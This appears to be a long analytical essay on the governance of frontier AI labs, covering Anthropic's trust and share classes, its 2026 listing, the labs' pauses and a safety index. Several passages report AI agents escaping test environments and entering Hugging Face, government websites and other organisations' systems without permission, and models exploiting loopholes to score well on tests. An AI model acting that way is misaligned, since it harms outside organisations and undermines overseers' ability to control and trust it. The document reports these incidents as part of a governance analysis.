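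The trust may have been entitled to a third director by then, because its rights grew with fundraising as well as with time, and Anthropic had raised about $7 billion in the year before May 2024. While the trustees agreed with Anthropic's leaders, they lost little by leaving a seat unused, because they could fill it later. In a sudden dispute, however, they would have had to recruit a director before they could win a vote, possibly within days, since OpenAI's crisis had lasted only five.

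Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, ahead of the four-year deadline, after the board grew to seven. New directors that year included Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both sit on the board's safety and risk committee, though neither made his career in AI safety.

The trustees' backgrounds changed in much the same way. The first five were:

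- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who led the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who led Evidence Action, a charity that works on global poverty
- Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, who was running Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports effective altruist projects

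TheWrap noted that at least two of Anthropic's trustees had ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, the only technical AI safety researcher among them, left in 2024 for a government job and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. By then the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

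After reading the prospectus, Zvi wrote that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That fairly describes its membership, though governance experience is useful too. Sutskever blamed the failure of Altman's dismissal partly on the inexperience of OpenAI's directors, and a former central banker is less likely to make the same mistakes. But trustees without technical expertise depend more on Anthropic's own staff to tell them when a model has become dangerous.

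### Five classes of shares

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholders. They had never had extra votes before. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. It described five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

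| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, and 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | One share with 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The trust | One share, which elects only the Class T directors | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
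| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

General votes cover most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of directors outside Class T. Class N shares usually become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to the public benefit fund, which can't vote with it.

The founders' Class F share works differently from the ten-vote shares at Meta and Alphabet. Its votes depend on how many votes all the Class A shares carry:

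Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 / 49.9

If Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes. Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough of his stock, but Anthropic's founders could give away every Class A share they own and still hold 50.1% of the votes. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so ten-vote shares like Zuckerberg's would have been a less reliable way for them to keep control.

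The founders also vote their own Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each has about 240 million of them, or 1.6% of Anthropic's total voting power after the listing. Their combined votes are therefore:

50.1% + 7 × 1.6% ≈ 61%

At the listing price, each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion. Together the founders held 61% of the company's general votes but owned only about 9% of its shares, with employees' stock options and restricted shares included in the total. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, which is higher than these figures imply, probably because it used a narrower count of shares.

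The seven founders still at Anthropic each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explained. If Dario and Daniela Amodei vote together, they need two of the other five, and defeating them takes four of those five. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no vote in Founder LLC. A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted the arrangement with SpaceX, where Musk holds the power himself.

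The Class F share will last until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. One or two founders could therefore control most general votes for several years, unless the terms of Founder LLC prevent it. After the share ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups, each serving a three-year term. An outsider who bought most of the voting stock would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect.

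### Who wins when the trust and founders disagree

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, describes a seven-member board. The trust elects three directors and stockholders elect three, with the founders holding a majority of the stockholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

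Other reports describe the trust as electing a majority of the board. They count the seventh director as one of the trust's, but the trust only nominates that director, and the appointment also requires consent. The table below assumes that the three directors on each side vote with the people who chose them.

| Dispute | What it takes to win | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The trust wants to replace one of its three directors | The trust's own vote | The trust wins |
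| The founders want to replace one of the three directors elected by stockholders | The Class F share | The founders win |
| Either side wants a different seventh director | The trust's nomination and the committee's consent | The current director stays |
| The trust wants to dismiss the chief executive | Four directors | The seventh director decides |
| The founders want to sell the company | Four directors and a stockholder vote | The seventh director decides |
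| A buyer wants the company and the founders refuse | Four directors and a stockholder vote | The founders win |

If the seventh seat is empty, the board can split three to three, and a tied proposal fails. A deadlock over that seat therefore helps whichever side wants no change. In a dispute over a chief executive or the speed of a training programme, the founders would usually be that side, because they already run the company.

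The founders' hold on the nominating committee may not be secure. A majority of a company's board usually decides who sits on its committees. If the seventh director sided with the trust, four directors might be able to change the committee's members and remove the founders' veto, unless Anthropic's charter specifies who sits on the committee.

Anthropic, like SpaceX, is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, in Anthropic's case because the trust can elect most of the directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The trust's power to elect most of the directors thus allows a founder to help decide whether the trust can fill the seat that completes its majority.

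The 2023 plan was simpler and gave the trust more power. The trust would have held three of five seats, and neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned needing a committee's consent. It can now fill three of seven seats freely. Under the rules published in 2023, changing the trust's rights required either the trustees' agreement or a supermajority of stockholders. If the trustees agreed to this change, they gave up the ability to replace a majority of directors on their own, perhaps because they thought the company would be more stable with a larger board and if a sudden dismissal were harder.

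Founder control of the three ordinary seats, by contrast, mainly reduced the voting power of future shareholders. Anthropic could have listed with the trust in place and one vote for every Class A share. The founders would then have had about 22% of the votes for those three directors, which would probably have given them a lot of influence without letting them choose all three.

Even if the trust's side won a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, the founders would keep the Class F share and could keep him on the board. They also run much of the company. Tom Brown heads compute, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect and Christopher Olah leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If they left with Amodei, Anthropic would lose the people it most needed to keep operating. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 when staff similarly threatened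 to leave.

The trust would be much stronger if the founders disagreed among themselves. Four founders could use the Class F share to replace all three directors elected by stockholders. The replacements and the trust's three directors would then provide six of the board's seven votes to appoint a new chief executive.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible because Class E gives employees votes on certain special matters, and since 2023 a supermajority of stockholders has been able to amend the trust without its consent. The founders already win ordinary votes, so employees' votes would most obviously be useful for reaching some higher threshold.

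But other accounts of the prospectus do not confirm that Class E works this way. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says only that the employees' votes cover limited matters. It is also unclear whether the founders' 50.1%, which applies to general matters, would count in full on an amendment to the trust. If it does, stockholders could not reach a supermajority without the founders, and the failsafe that Anthropic's lawyers described as protecting stockholders would mostly protect the founders.

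Even on Zvi's reading, founders and employees could change or remove the trust's rights but not overrule its individual decisions. For example, they could not vote down its choice for one of its three seats and leave the rest of the arrangement intact. An amendment would also be public and embarrassing for a company that advertises the trust as a safeguard.

The employees might not side with the founders. According to Zvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. People who have given away their shares have less to lose if the price falls, although many will want their chosen charities to receive more money. Class E ends when Class F does, so any power the two groups share would end then too.

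Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust would lose its share. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust because they leave most of the balancing to the directors.

### The $80 billion loss and the convertible notes

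Anthropic's prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. An accounting charge on convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the difference. Amazon made its first investment in Anthropic through convertible notes.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 100 million shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $40, the investor could convert the note into stock worth $4 billion. A company that reports the note at its current value must now show a debt of $4 billion instead of $1 billion, and it records the extra $3 billion as a loss:

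100 million × $40 − $1 billion = $3 billion

When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the company issues the shares, so it has not paid anyone the $3 billion. The loss falls on the existing owners, who end up with a smaller part of the company than if it had sold shares to the same investor at the higher price.

Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion at the end of June, but $113.2 billion of it came from changes in the value of its convertible notes. The deficit is therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic has spent. Zvi advised readers to treat the notes as already converted and to count the new shares when valuing the company.

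Convertible notes also helped the founders keep control, because lenders have no vote until they convert their notes into stock. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting stock. Anthropic raised billions of dollars this way without giving its largest suppliers a say in who sat on its board.

### The listing

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. Oreskovic (2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, even though technology stocks had been falling.

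Reports give several totals for the money raised because they count different sales:

| Sale | Shares | Amount at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by Anthropic | 956.35 million | $79.4 billion |
| Shares sold by the seven founders | 23.65 million | $2.0 billion |
| Private placement with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | About 313 million | $26 billion |
| Extra shares the underwriters could buy | Up to 147 million | Up to $12.2 billion |

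The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a total of more than $107 billion, which includes the private placement. Asianet Newsable treats the placement as part of the $81.3 billion, but 980 million shares at $83 each already add up to that amount. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives a possible total of $93.5 billion, which excludes the placement but includes the underwriters' option.

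The shares opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17, up 17% from the listing price. Each founder had sold about 3.4 million shares, roughly 1.4% of their holding, for $280 million.

Anthropic did not urgently need the money from a stock-market listing. It still had most of what it had raised since its founding, and OpenAI could still raise large sums privately after postponing its own listing. But Anthropic had signed compute commitments worth several times its cash. Public investors offered a much larger source of funds, and Anthropic gained access to their money without giving them control.

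### What public shareholders can do

Public investors bought only about 5% of the company. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that they could not change the result of a general stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic also warned that its structure could make it harder for investors to carry out an unwanted merger, take over the company by offering to buy its shares, or remove directors. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends for the foreseeable future.

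Shareholders have almost no power to act through voting if Anthropic's managers prove unequal to the job, and a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote that they could do "Nothing" in that case. They can, however, sue the directors for neglecting the balance between profit and public benefit. The listing cut the stake they need to sue from about $30 billion, at the listing valuation, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at $83. Delaware law still gives the directors wide discretion, so few such suits are likely to succeed.

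Investors can also sell their shares. If the price fell, the founders would keep their votes, but employees' stock would lose value and Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money. Anthropic's employees can now check the price of their stock every day. After OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in 2023, the trust would have to consider how Anthropic's employees might react before making any decision that might alarm the market.

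Public companies must also disclose more than private ones. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that this could matter as much as the special shares, because many more people would be asking Anthropic questions and the company would want to answer them. The trustees could also use the disclosures to check what managers told them.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The Class F share makes this promise easier to keep, since no investor can vote him out for delaying a model, but it protects him equally if he releases one too soon.

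### Is the trust powerless?

Gadinis thought the trust had only a limited ability to hold Anthropic to account. It can't make everyday decisions, and if it disagrees with the directors, it has to go to the effort of removing them and may not be able to remove a majority. The Los Angeles Times called the founders' control "impregnable" and said it was unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to correct founders who had lost their commitment to safety. Under the reported rules, the trustees would need the seventh director's support.

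The trust's designers expected directors to behave differently if they knew that a body with no financial interest had chosen them and could replace them, but never claimed that the trust would run the company. Such influence is hard to see from outside, because a director may object in private and the managers may then change the plan, so Anthropic's supporters can't point to much evidence that it works.

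There is no public record of the trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting the founders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic might never face that test in public if the trustees and founders keep wanting the same things.

OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so using that power would mean opposing their own decisions. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they supervise and can judge it more impartially, although they have fewer ways to act on their judgement.

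The trust could become much more powerful after the founders leave and the Class F share ends. Zvi expects this to happen well after Anthropic's leaders think AI will have transformed the world. If both are right, the founders will still have their votes during the years Anthropic created the trust for.

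## Who decided to pause, hold back or release models in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed or suspended work on some of their most capable models. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which a lab's own AI agents had got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had earlier withdrawn a promise to stop unilaterally if it could not make a model safe. Delay had a clear commercial downside, since all three companies were competing for customers and two were preparing to list their shares. So 2026 is a better test of the labs' boards, trusts and committees than the quieter years before it.

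### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that set out which safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

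On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", and pointed out that the research organisation RAND considered its own highest standard of security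 against theft "currently not possible" to meet.

Uncertain tests could equally justify a stricter rule, under which a lab waits until it gets a clear answer. Anthropic's case for the change therefore rests mostly on competition. Its remaining promises to delay also depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
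| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The last row follows from the others and describes the race that Anthropic's leaders say they fear most.

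Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto they did not have in 2023. The veto exists only in company policy, however, and the board can change that policy without the trustees' agreement after consulting them. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions.

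The trustees might have been expected to resist the February rewrite. Anthropic did not mention their views when it announced the change. If they had objected strongly, they could have replaced the directors they had elected, but there is no sign that they tried.

The change cost Anthropic no revenue but somewhat damaged its reputation. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called such revisions a "moving goalpost". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic has announced no such plan, but it no longer promises to withhold such systems in a close race.

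The same reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Labs with a trust, a foundation, a large parent company and a single founder in charge had all moved the same way, but their decisions weren't independent. Once one lab makes its pledge depend on what its rivals do, the others have less reason to keep an unconditional one.

### Pressure from the government

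Two days after the rewrite, Dario Amodei turned down Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human control. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contractors' work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night, and Altman said it contained similar limits.

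Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Amodei's refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and potentially much larger sales to companies that also work for the military. Anthropic's board could have overruled him. Amazon and Google had a commercial interest in a settlement but no votes to force one. The dispute does not seem to have done lasting harm to Anthropic's business, since its revenue kept growing quickly afterwards.

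Anthropic continued to do military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

The US government also affected when the public could use new models. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities.

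Anthropic had also limited access to an earlier Mythos model. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of partners, such as banks and big technology companies, could use it, and that Anthropic was adding another 150 organisations. A lab loses less money from a limited release than from a pause, because large customers can still pay for the model.

### OpenAI stops and restarts training

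OpenAI paused research in which its models could run code or reach the internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It soon restored a more limited system and reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. On 18 August Altman announced that OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning, a pause that lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the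 company had moved resources into safety.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

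On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent in finishing tasks, which is one of the main things customers want from an agent. But that persistence also contributed to the risk of unauthorised behaviour, and OpenAI had to weigh the two.

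By early December, outside testers were evaluating OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that it exploited loopholes to score well in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Anthropic's latest models did so in 4.1% of cases. The result suggests that OpenAI used the extra time well, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. The tests also came from Gray Swan, a start-up co-founded by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

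OpenAI's caution came late. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders in each risk area reported to Jain.

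Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the pauses hurt the company. It lost a planned autumn release and at least two weeks of some of its most valuable training, while Anthropic and Google continued to release models. Its fourth-quarter sales were running well below its internal forecast, but the missed release is only one possible reason.

Altman also gave safety as a reason for postponing OpenAI's stock-market listing, saying that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI also wanted to see how investors received other listings first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

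OpenAI slowed down only in some areas. On the day of the New York Times report, it presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. In November it let only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

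### Anthropic, Meta and the bodies that stayed silent

Anthropic had similar accidents. By September it had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's, and Anthropic still launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

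Meta also disclosed a testing incident that summer. In September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Who could have overruled it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites its framework | The board, on a proposal from management | The trust, indirectly, by replacing directors | Criticism |
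| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | The board | Federal business |
| OpenAI pauses training | Altman in August, the company in September | The company's board | At least two weeks of some training |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Management, after researchers raised concerns | The company's board | A planned October release |
| Anthropic halts evaluations | Management | The board | Several weeks of some tests and training |
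| Meta delays a Muse model | Zuckerberg | Nobody with enough votes | Not public |

The available accounts describe no action by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust in these cases. Kolter testified that his committee had twice asked for a delay, but that was in the spring, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee may have advised OpenAI's managers privately in the autumn, but Altman and Jain gave the public explanations.

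Most of the pauses could not show whether these bodies would overrule managers. OpenAI's committee can stop a release but can't order one, so it has nothing to overrule when managers themselves decide to wait. Its power to stop a release would have mattered more earlier in the year, when executives were reportedly dismissing warnings, but there is no public evidence that those warnings reached the committee.

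The labs' internal rules also leave final decisions to management. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are controlled in three different ways, but all disclosed security incidents and delays within about three months. The shared cause was probably that their agents had become good enough at hacking to escape test environments that had held earlier models. Governance may still have affected how strongly each lab responded. OpenAI paused the most, but it had also had the most serious known incident, so its foundation may not have been the reason.

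### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Six weeks later Anthropic had to explain this position to investors. Zvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept the embedded evaluators but would not slow down further unless the rest of the industry did too. He also thought its business plan centered on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

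The emphasis changed with the audience. In September Amodei described the pace of progress as a danger. In October Anthropic warned its shareholders about the danger of falling behind and, according to Yeni Şafak, also told them that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. These positions don't contradict each other outright, because Amodei had asked for a collective slowdown and Anthropic had already made its own promises conditional in February.

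Anthropic's sales figures help explain its reluctance to act alone. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month halt would have cost the company less than that share of its sales, because many customers would have kept using the older models. But Epoch AI estimated that open models, which were cheaper, were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so customers would have had good alternatives well before the halt ended.

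On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for stricter rules and pointed to their own pauses in testing and releases (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Binding rules would also apply to competitors that had not paused, so neither company would have to wait while a rival sold its next model. The two companies' public and commercial interests therefore aligned.

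### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Brockman signed for the five labs, and Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the labs' computing, so two of the companies best placed to enforce a slowdown took on no obligations under it.

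Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks. A company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

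The reported terms leave a lot of room for interpretation and do not give the committee power to stop a release. OpenAI's existing safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to replace the directors who would supervise them, so those directors' independence depends largely on the founders' restraint.

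The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

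### How outsiders graded the labs

The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey. The experts chose their own weights. The institute then averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
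|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The "existential safety" column measures how well each company has prepared for AI that could threaten humanity's survival or escape its control. All nine companies did badly on it, so the differences in the overall ranking come mostly from the other columns.

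The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index covers Anthropic's February rewrite but not the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses or the accord. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers were already prominent critics of how companies develop advanced AI, and that four companies, all in the bottom half, had not answered the survey. Mistral, a French company, objected that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own safeguards.

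The table doesn't show that a trust makes a lab safer than a founder does, partly because the reviewers graded governance itself. A company with an impressive structure therefore scores higher even if the structure changes nothing. Averaging the other five letter grades roughly corrects for this. Anthropic then scores 2.46, OpenAI 2.12, Google DeepMind 2.00 and Meta 1.00. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.65 to 0.46.

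A larger problem is that the nine companies differ in too many other ways. They work in different countries, vary greatly in wealth and follow different policies on open models. Their structures also reflect their founders' views. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and that worry also led them to create the trust and fund safety research. The company might have earned a similar grade without the trust.

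Changes in a single company's grade are a little more informative, because its structure stays the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F, while Zuckerberg and Musk kept full control of their companies.

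## Would AI have developed the same way without these decisions?

Arguments about how AI might otherwise have developed often mix up three questions: when a technology arrives, which company leads, and how carefully companies handle it. A decision can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, OpenAI may have brought large language models forward by a year and determined which company became best known, without changing what anyone could do with the models in 2026.

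### OpenAI's early bet on scale

The best-known counterfactual claim, from the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern, is that large language models came early because OpenAI believed in them and richer labs did not. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, budgets and people to build something like GPT-3, but did not believe that making a simple model much bigger would lead to general intelligence. In his account, Google Brain was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind expected to rebuild the brain's abilities one at a time, with a new algorithm for each.

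Gwern connected these beliefs to funding. DeepMind could be patient because Google funded it. OpenAI had no such backer and could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting on an unpopular idea. Gwern was inferring this from outside the labs, but it fits OpenAI's early emails, in which its founders worried constantly about being irrelevant next to Google.

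There is good evidence that the rivals had the means. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind described in 2017. Part of the theory was also available, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early study of scaling that year.

It is harder to show that the rivals lacked conviction. In October 2020, five months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Gwern pointed out that nobody had published anything close to it, and he doubted that DeepMind or Google was building something larger in private. About two months later, DeepMind finished training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for another year, so even a well-informed outsider could not see how quickly the lab had moved.

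### The models that followed GPT-3

Ben Cottier made the most detailed study of how rivals caught up, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), for Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, built a database of the models, and consulted around 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned by predicting text, used all its parameters for every word and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train.

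Thirteen models met his definition by September 2022, including GPT-3. Several developers never disclosed when they finished training.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Not disclosed | May 2020 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | Not disclosed | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | Not disclosed | August 2021 |
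| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | Not disclosed | October 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Not disclosed | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | 260 billion | Not disclosed | December 2021 |
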